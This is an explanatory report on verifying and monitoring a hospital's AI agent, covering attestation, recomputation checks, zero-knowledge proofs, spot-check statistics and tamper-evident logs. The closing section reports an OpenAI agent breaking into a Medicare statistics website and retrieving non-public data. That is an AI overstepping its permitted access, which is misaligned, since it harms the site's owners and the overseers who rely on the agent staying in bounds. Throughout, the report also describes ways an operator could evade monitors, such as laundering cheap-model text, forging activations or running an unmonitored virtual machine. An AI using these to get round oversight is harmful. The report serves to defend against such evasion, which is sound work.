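Published research has shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat its TEE's protection. After one such result in October 2025, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that its technology wasn't designed to resist physical attacks and that it planned no fix. Intel (2025) also said that the research didn't change its position that such attacks were out of scope. However, AMD did issue updates for another flaw that required physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered that flaw out of scope.

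Some descriptions of TEEs are more optimistic. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the research organisation RAND, repeats one firm's claim that they are "tamper-proof against physical access". The hospital should rely instead on the chip makers' own descriptions of their products.

The hospital has more reason to worry about physical access than a customer who rents a machine from a large cloud company to keep data from hackers, because the hospital is using the TEE to check the operator. If the operator keeps the server in its own office, it can open the server's case. An attestation doesn't by itself show whose building the chip is in.

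The hospital can require the operator to rent its machines from a cloud company with no stake in the agent. The operator would then need help from that company's staff to tamper with the hardware. The hospital would rely on the cloud company as well as the chip maker, as Jin and colleagues did when they trusted Amazon to report what its TEE had measured. The hospital's gateway can also refuse servers that lack the latest security updates, because the evidence in services such as Cohere's includes the patch level.

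### What one attested layer leaves open

Even with perfect hardware, an attestation covers only the programs in the TEE. Zhou and colleagues divide an AI service into five layers. Suppose the hospital's operator attests only the server that runs the model:

| Layer | What happens there | What the hospital still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model supply | The developer trains the weights | Whether the weights contain a backdoor |
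| Model server | The host runs the weights | Very little, if the measurement includes the weights and settings |
| Interface | A gateway forwards requests and counts tokens | Whether this request went to the attested server, and whether the bill is right |
| Context | The operator adds its system prompt and the patient's records | Whether the prompt contains an instruction to save time or money |
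| Output | The operator's software delivers the reply | Whether the software changed the reply on the way |

Operators can limit what a gateway reveals. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* reports a test in which researchers put distinctive markers in a prompt, an answer and an access credential. A normal gateway exposed all three to the software that handles its business functions, while a gateway with a protected data path exposed none.

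Operators can close these gaps by attesting each part and having each part check the next before sending it anything. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a system that attests every service separately and protects the connections between them. Attesting every part gives reviewers much more code to read, and the hospital has to approve a new measurement each time any part is updated.

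### Speed, price and availability

The protection now slows recent chips only slightly, at least on well-configured servers. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured the slowdown on NVIDIA's older H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured it on the newer B200, and NVIDIA tested its own B300. All four tests compared the same hardware with and without the protection.

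| Measured by | Chip | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% fewer tokens per second |
| Wang and colleagues, at Mozilla | H100 | 15% and 17.5% fewer tokens per second for two models |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% when tuned, 30–40% with standard software |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% fewer tokens per second |

NVIDIA claims in a headline that its chips run at 98% of normal speed with protection on, but its own table shows larger losses under many loads. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company and measured speed without testing whether the protection holds, but their explanation for the wide range is plausible. For every token, the processor sends the graphics chip many small jobs, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In a synthetic test with about 181 jobs per step, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection, but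 only 1.04 times as long when they bundled the jobs into one.

Methods that need no special hardware are far slower. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that computes on encrypted data and produces about 0.2 tokens per second.

Companies that sell attested inference include Cohere, NEAR AI, Tinfoil, RedPill and Venice. Middle East AI News reports that Enclave42, a small Dubai company, also sells it and lets customers request and check the evidence themselves. An operator can also rent protected machines and build its own service. Google Cloud offers them with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and Phala's *Trusted AI* lists an H200 chip from $4.40 an hour and a B300 from $8.20.

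Attested inference is harder to get for the best-known closed models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock didn't offer it through their model interfaces in September 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI didn't document any. The paper describes the hardware as ready and estimates that providers could comply if a regulator required attestation within two or three years.

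If the hospital wants hardware evidence of which model writes its replies, it therefore probably has to choose an operator that runs an open-weight model on an attested server. Before switching, it should test whether that model gives equally good medical advice. If the hospital prefers a closed model, the operator can still run the system prompt, tools and guardrail in a TEE, but the hospital will have to keep checking the model from outside every month.

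## Recomputing or proving individual answers

Attestation requires the hospital to rely on a chip maker. The hospital can avoid this by checking the computation behind a reply instead of the machine that ran it. Either someone with a reference copy of the model repeats the computation, or the provider supplies a mathematical proof that it computed the reply correctly.

### Why exact repetition fails

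An honest provider would often fail the most obvious check, which is to give the reference copy the same request, with random sampling switched off, and see whether it gives the same reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same request 1,000 times on the same software, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

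Rerunning the same model on the same prompt can give a different answer because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way. If it adds 4 + 4 first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. When two possible next tokens have almost the same score, rounding can change which one scores higher, and every later token then continues a different text.

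Some software fixes the order of the additions and gives identical results as long as the model, the software and the chip stay the same. A verifier with the same setup could compare outputs directly. Most verifiers won't have the same setup, so they need a check that tolerates rounding differences.

### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues propose Token-DiFR, in which the verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into the reference copy instead of generating a new answer. The reference copy scores every possible token at every position in one pass. The verifier judges each token given the provider's text before it, so one rounding difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

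The provider and the verifier also share a random seed, a number that fixes all the random draws. Common serving software picks each token as follows:

1. The model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $\ell_i$.
2. The seed yields a random fraction $u_i$ for each token, and the software converts it into *Gumbel noise*, $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$.
3. The software multiplies the noise by the temperature $T$ (the setting that controls how random the answers are), adds it to the score, and picks the token with the highest total, $z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$.

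The verifier repeats these steps with the same seed and finds its own winner, $\hat t$. If the provider claims that the software picked $t^*$, the gap is

$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}$$

Suppose the two possible tokens are "rest", with a score of 5.0, and "call", with a score of 4.8. The seed gives fractions of 0.405 and 0.578, which become noise of 0.1 and 0.6. At a temperature of 1, the totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so "call" wins. The gap is zero if the provider claims "call" and 0.3 if it claims "rest".

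Without the seed, the verifier would know only that the model picks "rest" about 55% of the time and "call" about 45%, so either token would be plausible, whereas the seed leaves only one that fits. Rounding rarely changes which token wins. For example, if the provider's chip computes 4.79 instead of 4.8, "call" still wins. Rounding can change the winner only when the totals are nearly tied, and then the gap is tiny. The verifier caps the largest gaps so that a few outliers don't dominate, averages the gaps over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average is higher than an honest provider's machines produce.

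Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. When the provider was honest, over 98% of its tokens exactly matched the verifier's. With 300 tokens of output, which two of the hospital agent's replies might contain, the method separated 4-bit versions from the originals with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Detecting smaller changes took more text, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at 8-bit precision.

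The results were weaker when the researchers accepted several kinds of chip as honest. For the largest model, the method then failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, though it succeeded when the provider and verifier used the same hardware. One popular software package produced gaps about as large as the 8-bit memory did, and the researchers left it out of their honest baseline. The verifier also has to decide which hardware and software to accept as honest when it sets the contract's tolerance.

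Tests without a shared seed are easier to evade. The researchers adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its answers were, on average, as likely as the original's. A check of average likelihood then did little better than chance at detecting the change, while Token-DiFR still detected it.

To use Token-DiFR, the verifier needs the weights, the complete prompt (including the operator's system prompt), the sampling procedure and the seed. The hospital should choose the seed, because a provider that chose it could try many seeds and keep the answer it preferred. At temperature zero, sampling adds no noise, so anyone with an open-weight model can already check a host of that model this way. But a dishonest host could run the real model only for requests at temperature zero.

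### Activation fingerprints

A degraded model often picks the same token as the original, so comparing only tokens misses much of the evidence. The two models' activations differ even when their tokens match. Sending all the activations would take thousands of numbers per token, so the provider sends a short summary called a fingerprint.

TOPLOC, a method from 2025, records the values and positions of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that each record takes up 258 bytes. Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, combines the activations using random weights that both sides derive from a shared seed. Suppose the activations are 3, 1 and 2 and the weights are +1, −1 and +1. The provider sends 3 − 1 + 2 = 4. The verifier's chip computes the first activation as 3.01 and gets a sum of 4.01, which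 is close enough. A 4-bit model with activations of 3.4, 0.8 and 2.1 would have sent 4.7. The full method sends several such sums and measures the distance between the provider's sums and the verifier's. It detected 4-bit versions almost perfectly from two tokens, and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

A matching fingerprint shows that the text is consistent with the model, but not that the model wrote it. An employee of the operator could write "take two more tablets", run that sentence through the genuine model, and record the activations, and the fingerprint would match.

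Karvonen and colleagues answer that a provider trying to save money gains nothing from this, since it must still run the expensive model to produce the fingerprint. That seems too strong, because they also report that a model often reads existing text three to five times faster than it writes new text, since it can process many tokens at once. A provider could therefore save money by having a cheap model write each reply and the expensive one read it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls this "laundering". Token-DiFR would expose it, because many of the cheap model's tokens wouldn't be the ones the seed selects. Critical services should therefore use both methods, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend.

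### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers in it. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. With each reply, it sends a proof that the model with those weights gives that reply to the customer's request. The customer can check the proof without the weights or a graphics chip.

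It may seem odd that checking a computation can take less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. It multiplies the second matrix by them and gets 17 and 23, then multiplies the first matrix by those and gets 63 and 143. Multiplying the claimed result by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 145 and the check would have failed. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes thousands of times less work than the full multiplication. Real proof systems use more elaborate versions of the idea that don't require the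 verifier to see the matrices.

Producing the proof is the slow part. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, at one pass per token.

Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic built one, FlashProve, with collaborators at two universities and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the other.

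| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one graphics chip | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times as long | 41 to 50 times as long |
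| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The comparisons with running the model use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. FlashProve needs about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

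At that speed, proving a million 1,024-token requests a month would keep about four graphics chips busy. But the 1,024-token limit covers both the prompt and the reply, and a patient's records could easily be longer. Sable can handle longer texts, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proving a million requests of that length would cost $64,000 a month, and proving a random 1% of them would cost $640.

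Sable suits only models with public weights, because each proof reveals a little about the computation. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model.

Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the results of ordinary arithmetic on graphics chips depend on the order of rounding. The provider therefore has to serve that version too, or its honest replies may fail the check. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Anthropic's researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary serving software, and none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. The whole-number version may also be slightly worse than the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two newer Qwen models scored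 within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

A customer also has to know which tokens a proof covers. By default, FlashProve proves only one token per request. An optional setting checks every token of the reply, but less strictly. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and that a reply cut short passes as a complete one. Sable's proof covers every token, the random choices and where the reply ends. The ending matters to the hospital because a provider could otherwise cut "unless you have chest pain" from the end of a reply.

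### Cheaper proofs with weaker guarantees

Several protocols from 2026 save work by proving only part of the computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, follow random paths through the model. Each neuron in a network computes its activation from those of the neurons that feed into it:

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

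Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The check works as follows:

1. The provider puts all the activations into a Merkle tree and publishes its root.
2. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer. The provider reveals its activation and those of the neurons feeding into it.
3. The verifier uses the genuine weights to check that the equation holds.
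4. The verifier picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input, which it already knows.

Checking scattered neurons would work less well, because in the researchers' experiments a substitute's errors typically showed up only in the later layers.

The provider's extra work takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the verifier gets only what Anchuri and colleagues call *other-model soundness*, which means it can detect a provider that ran a model whose behaviour differs substantially from that of the promised one. This guarantee doesn't cover a model that behaves almost identically, such as a good 8-bit version, or a provider that forges activations to suit a false answer. The researchers tried several ways to forge activations and all failed, but they only conjecture that forging is hard.

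*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) checks selected layers instead of paths. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the method added about a tenth of a second to a ten-second answer, and the verifier needed 12 milliseconds and no graphics chip. It caught 96% of the attacks tried in the paper, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. It concentrates on the layers that influence the answer most, but picks some at random so that a provider can't safely cheat in the others. It also adds another root of trust, a party that must generate some secret numbers at the start and keep them hidden, since anyone who had them could forge proofs.

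Sampling can also reduce the time full proofs take. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a computation into 47 chunks. The provider cryptographically commits to the numbers passed between chunks before it learns which chunks it must prove. Proving seven chunks took 22% of the time needed for all 47, but a single false chunk would usually go undetected.

Song's FlashProve-Next samples parts of a computation done with ordinary serving software and accepts each part if it is correct to within rounding error, so the provider doesn't have to serve a whole-number model. But at the default settings, the provider can skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times the proving work. Song's design also doesn't cover small changes made to a reply after an honest computation.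 Replacing "don't" with "do" saves the provider no money but could kill a patient, so the hospital needs a check that covers every token.

### Settling a dispute by bisection

Two parties that have both run a computation can settle a disagreement without anyone repeating all of it. Suppose a computation has eight steps, and the operator and a challenger agree on the input but not on the result. A referee asks each for a hash of its numbers after step 4. The hashes match, so the disagreement starts later. The hashes after step 6 differ, but those after step 5 match, so the parties disagree about step 6. The referee recomputes only that step, starting from the numbers that both accept, and sees who is wrong.

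When two sides report different results for the same computation, a referee can find the step where they first diverge by asking questions that each halve the part in dispute. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 questions. Verde, a 2025 system, uses this approach for AI models and recomputes only the operation where the two sides diverge. A contract can make the side that loses the dispute forfeit a deposit.

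Bisection works only if at least one party is honest. If the challenger colludes with the operator, or copies the operator's result to save effort, there is no disagreement to investigate. The challenger also needs the model's weights, and both parties must add numbers in the same order, or two honest parties will dispute a rounding difference. The dispute may also be settled too late for a patient who has already followed the AI's advice.

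VeriLLM, a system by Wang, Li and colleagues, tries to make honest checkers easier to find. It draws them at random from a network of computers, and each checker runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model. Each must also submit a sample of the numbers its copy computes internally, to expose checkers that skip the work. Anyone who disputes the verdict can appeal once to a newly drawn group. The system therefore needs an honest majority across the whole network, but not in every group.

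Wang, Li and colleagues estimate the computation a check needs, as a share of the original computation, by dividing the prompt's length by the combined length of prompt and answer. Their estimate is about 1%, but the same formula gives 90% if the hospital's agent reads 900 tokens of records to write a 100-token reply.

### How many replies to check

The hospital doesn't have to check every reply. Suppose the operator cheats on a fraction $q$ of requests, and a check of a dishonest reply detects the cheating with probability $d$. A check of one random reply then misses with probability $1-qd$. As with a run of harmless replies, the probabilities multiply over $k$ independent checks, so the chance of catching the operator at least once is

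$$P = 1-(1-qd)^k$$

| Share of replies affected ($q$) | Chance that one check detects it ($d$) | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 29 |
| 5% | 1 | 59 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 119 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,995 |

The contract requires detecting another model if it produces a tenth of the replies. Comparing samples from outside would take about 25,000 replies to do this. Recomputation might need only 29, because the hospital can judge each reply separately, so replies from the correct model don't weaken the evidence from the others.

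In practice the hospital would need more than 29 checks, because it also wants at most a 1% chance of accusing an honest operator in a given month. With 29 checks, each can have at most about a 1 in 2,900 chance of a false alarm. Such a strict threshold makes cheating harder to detect in a short reply, which lowers $d$. A valid proof avoids this problem, as long as the operator serves the same version of the model that it proves.

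The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict which replies the hospital will check. Before the hospital draws the sample, the operator should cryptographically commit to its records for the month, and the hospital should count any missing record as a failed check. Even then, random checks are no better than random test questions at catching a single malicious reply.

### Hidden reasoning tokens

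Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that the hidden reasoning tokens on a customer's bill often outnumber the answer's tokens by more than ten to one. CoIn, the billing check that uses a Merkle tree, requires the provider to build the tree from a fingerprint of each hidden token. The tree lets the customer check the count, but a provider could fill it with meaningless tokens, so CoIn also tests whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer. In tests, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of the cheating. Padding that stays on the subject would presumably be harder to detect. An auditor allowed to see the reasoning could recompute it with the shared seed, which would expose any tokens the model didn't choose.

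### Who can check a closed model

If a model is closed, only its developer and the cloud companies licensed to host it can hold a reference copy. An auditor could use a copy on the developer's premises. Alternatively, the developer could place a copy in a TEE that reveals only the result of each check, but the hospital would then depend on a chip maker again.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a reference copy, but the developer has to produce it. Ticong reports that Anthropic hasn't announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services. The hospital would also need to know which model the published cryptographic commitment stands for, since a developer could commit to a weaker model and prove every reply correctly. To address this, the hospital can require proofs during its own tests before launch. If the later proofs refer to the same cryptographic commitment, the model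 that passed those tests also answered the patients.

Like the identity tests, these checks don't replace the clinicians' grading. If the contracted model tells a patient with chest pain to rest, the recomputed tokens will still match and the proof will still be valid.

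## Monitoring after approval

The hospital's checks cover the agent only as it was at the time. The agent could pass them all in March and give worse advice in April because the operator changed a setting or a server developed a fault. The hospital therefore has to keep checking after approval and decide in advance what would make it stop using the service.

### Anthropic's serving bugs

Even an honest provider can take weeks to notice that its service has got worse. In August 2025 Anthropic's service had three overlapping bugs. The first began on August 5 and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Users complained early that month, but their complaints looked like the usual ones. New software on August 25 and 26 added two more. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could drop the most likely next token. On August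 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first bug much worse. Anthropic began investigating in late August, started rolling out a fix for the routing on September 4 and finished on September 18.

Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, and the company had no clear way to connect complaints to recent changes. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

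The faulty routing tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one misrouted message. If the hospital tested its agent from a single account, it might reach a healthy server every time, so it should check replies to many different patients.

### How long a breach lasts

Suppose each day's checks detect a continuing breach with probability $p$. The hospital waits one day, and with probability $1-p$ it has to start waiting again. The expected wait $E$, in days, is therefore

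$$E = 1 + (1-p)E \;\Rightarrow\; E = \frac{1}{p}$$

If $p$ is 0.1, the average wait is 10 days, but about 5% of breaches last more than four weeks.

The spot-check formula gives $p$ for any number of daily checks. The table below assumes that the agent sends 33,000 replies a day, each to a different patient, and that a check always identifies an affected reply.

| Share of replies affected | 10 checks a day | 100 checks a day |
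|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 days, 5,100 patients | 1 day, 3,300 patients |
| 0.8% | 13 days, 3,400 patients | 1.8 days, 480 patients |
| 0.1% | 100 days, 3,300 patients | 10.5 days, 350 patients |

Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. With 100 checks a day, Anthropic would have found it in under two days on average if the checks caught every misrouted answer. Real checks would miss some.

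A small breach takes longer to find but affects fewer patients each day. These effects nearly cancel, so the number of patients affected is roughly the number of daily replies divided by the number of daily checks. To keep the number of patients affected near 100, the hospital would need about 330 checks a day. Large breaches affect more patients than this rule predicts because the hospital finds them only at the end of the day, so it should spread its checks over the day.

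More frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A daily test with a false-positive rate of 1% wrongly flags an honest operator three or four times a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces this to about once every three years, but the test then misses more breaches.

The best testing schedule depends on whether the hospital is more worried about accidental faults or cheating. If a fault begins on a random day, a test every Monday finds it after four days on average. If the hospital instead tests each day with a probability of one in seven, the average rises to seven days, but the operator can't avoid detection by behaving only on Mondays. Cheap automated checks can run every day, so only the expensive tests need to be scheduled at random.

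### A plan for the hospital

The operator should announce some changes before making them. The three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code in 2026 left the weights alone, and each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so InfoQ reports that users described wildly different symptoms. Anthropic rejected the charge that it hadn't been transparent. It told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full and shipped the fixes. That helps users understand what happened, but the hospital needs to know about a new prompt before its patients receive the replies. Its contract could require:

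- five working days' notice of a new model, precision, system prompt, guardrail, tool or default setting, so that the hospital can test it first;
- notice within 24 hours of an emergency security fix;
- a dated log entry, without notice, for a replaced server, a change in routing or an update to the serving software.

The hospital could use the log entries to see what changed just before complaints rose, which Anthropic had trouble doing. Announcing every routine change would make the important ones easy to miss.

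The hospital then repeats its tests. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Check | When | What triggers suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute 100 delivered replies, if the model's weights are public | Daily, at random times | A failed test, confirmed by a second sample |
| Run a grader over 1,000 random replies and have clinicians read those it flags | Daily | Three harmful replies in a calendar week |
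| Send difficult messages from fictitious patients | On random days, about once a week | Two failures on a case that the agent passed before approval |
| Compare the configuration with the contract | At every connection if the hardware attests it, otherwise at unannounced audits | Any unannounced change to a part that requires notice |
| Read patients' complaints | Daily | A complaint that leads clinicians to a continuing danger |

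If the model is closed, the hospital has to rely on its monthly comparison from outside instead of the first check, so it will take longer to detect a model substitution.

A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies gives the clinicians about ten replies to read each day, which takes 20 minutes of their combined time. If the grader catches 90% of harmful replies, an agent exactly at the limit of 1 harmful reply in 10,000 would reach the weekly threshold of three in about 3% of weeks, while an agent with ten times that rate would reach it in 95% of weeks. A single harmful reply should prompt a review but not a suspension, because the contract permits a few.

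Suspending the service is also risky, because the hospital's nurses can't suddenly answer 33,000 messages a day. The operator should keep the last approved configuration ready so the gateway can switch back to it. If that configuration isn't safe either, the gateway can forward urgent messages to nurses and notify other patients to expect a delay.

### Logs that reveal tampering

For each reply, the operator should record the time, the configuration, the guardrail's verdict, and hashes of the message and the reply. It should also keep encrypted copies of both texts in case somebody has to investigate. But an operator that has made a mistake may be tempted to edit its records.

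A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The operator hashes each new entry together with the previous hash, so changing entry 500 changes every hash from the 500th onwards. If the operator sends the latest hash to the hospital each evening, it can't later rewrite that day's entries without producing a hash that differs from the hospital's copy. If nobody outside had kept a hash, the operator could rewrite the whole chain undetected.

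To confirm that one entry is in a chain, the hospital has to recompute all the later hashes. A Merkle tree avoids that work and can also show that the operator only added to the log. Suppose the log held entries A and B yesterday, and the hospital kept their combined hash, called the root. Today the operator adds C and D and sends the hospital their combined hash. The hospital hashes it together with yesterday's root. If the result matches today's root, A and B haven't changed.

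### A signed receipt for each reply

The hospital can also ask for a receipt with every reply. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format for receipts that a program signs inside a TEE. The proposal is an individual's draft, not a standard. It is among the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards, and it expires on January 6, 2027.

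A receipt contains hashes of the model, the request and the reply, along with a time, a serial number and the measurements of the TEE. It typically takes up less than a kilobyte, so a million of them would fit in a gigabyte. The hospital's gateway would check each one as follows:

1. Verify the signature before reading anything else in the receipt.
2. Hash the patient's message and the reply, and compare the results with the receipt.
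3. Compare the model's hash with the one in the contract.
4. Confirm that the receipt contains the nonce that the gateway sent with the message.
5. Check the TEE's attestation as it would for any connection, and confirm that it covers the key that signed the receipt.

Without the last step, the hospital knows only that somebody with a key signed some statements.

Tsyrulnikov acknowledges several limits to what a valid receipt proves. The hashes identify a request and a reply, but they don't prove that the model produced that reply. The model's hash identifies its files, but the serving software may run them at lower precision. The timestamp comes from the program's own clock. The format also covers only the main processor's TEE, so the hospital would have to check the graphics chip's attestation separately.

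The receipt has to come from a program whose input the hospital can reproduce. If the model server signs it, the hashed request will include the operator's system prompt, so the hospital can't reproduce the hash without knowing that prompt. A wrapper around the whole agent, like the one in Proof-of-Guardrail, could hash the patient's original message instead. The draft leaves separate hashes for the system prompt and retrieved documents to a future version.

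### Events that never reach the log

Hash chains and Merkle trees can help detect changes to a log's entries, but they can't reveal events that were never logged. An operator that serves a million replies can log 990,000 of them accurately and leave out the other 10,000.

Serial numbers help a little, because if receipts 41 and 43 arrive without 42, the hospital can ask about the missing one. But Tsyrulnikov's numbers restart whenever the program does, and a compromised program could assign arbitrary numbers.

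The hospital's gateway offers a better solution because every reply has to pass through it to reach a patient. The gateway can hold each reply until it receives a receipt and a proof that the receipt is in the log, so that every delivered reply has an entry even if the operator would rather omit it.

The hospital's gateway can't record what the operator sends elsewhere, such as a copy of a conversation sent from its server to an advertiser. To record that, all traffic leaving the server would have to pass through a logging point that the operator can't avoid, such as network equipment run by an independent cloud company. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for whole data centres. Encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and an auditor picks packets at random. The company being audited then has to show that each selected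 packet matches an entry it had already committed to, and reproduce the computation behind it.

Even this can miss work that produces little traffic. Gloria Z estimates that a data centre with 10,000 chips could hide 1% of its computing power and use it to perform $10^{24}$ operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty on AI, in about 100 days. Auditors could look for hidden work by measuring the machines' electricity use, or by demanding quick calculations that a chip can finish in time only if it already holds the declared model in memory. A hospital has much less reason than a government to pay for such checks.

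### Monitoring without reading conversations

Someone has to check the records for signs of danger, but patients may not want the operator's staff to read their messages. Gloria Z proposes monitoring inside a TEE, where a safety classifier screens every conversation and a second sealed system decides how to handle those it flags. The monitoring program adds only a summary to a tamper-evident log. An auditor reads the program's code and checks the attestation to confirm that this program is running, without seeing any conversation.

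At the hospital, the grader could read all 33,000 replies a day and publish only the number it flagged. With the error rates above, it would flag about 333 a day if the agent was at its limit and about 359 if harm became ten times as common. The daily number varies by about 18 by chance, so one day's count wouldn't reliably reveal the increase. Over a week, the difference grows to about 185 replies and chance variation only to about 48, so the increase would be clear. A flu outbreak could produce the same rise by changing what patients ask, and clinicians would need permission to read a sample of replies to determine the cause.

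There are several objections:

- The operator can start a second virtual machine on the same computer without the monitor. The monitored machine can't see it, and its attestation stays valid.
- The measurement may leave out settings that change what the program does. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which heavily emphasised this weakness.
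- An attacker might take over the program after it starts, while the measurement still describes the program that was loaded.
- Chip makers could use their signing keys to approve false attestations, and an operator with access to the machine could attack the hardware.

Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem, but mainly has a treaty between hostile governments in mind. A small operator is much less likely than a government to have a chip maker's help, so the unmonitored virtual machine is probably the more practical worry for the hospital. The hospital's gateway can ensure that patients' messages go only to the attested program, and a reviewer of that program's code can confirm that it doesn't forward the messages to another machine.

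### The Medicare disclosure

Monitoring also has to lead to a timely report. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays in reporting the breach from emails and messages released to parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
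| June 19 | An internal agent researching medical spending gets into the site and retrieves public and non-public data |
| August 12 | By this date OpenAI has recorded the incident, after a review of past runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
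| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the site |
| September 19 | By now the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator know |

OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The defence minister said the site held only aggregated data (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). The government's own systems hadn't detected the intrusion.

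OpenAI was able to find the incident almost eight weeks later, among what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", because the agent's activity had left records. If OpenAI had deleted those records after 30 days, it might never have found the incident. The hospital should therefore require its operator to keep records for at least a year and to search them again whenever somebody discovers a new kind of failure.

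A promise to report incidents within 24 hours of discovery would have covered the 29 days after August 12, but not the 54 days before it. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that reporting such incidents was at their own discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing and described new internal safeguards, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

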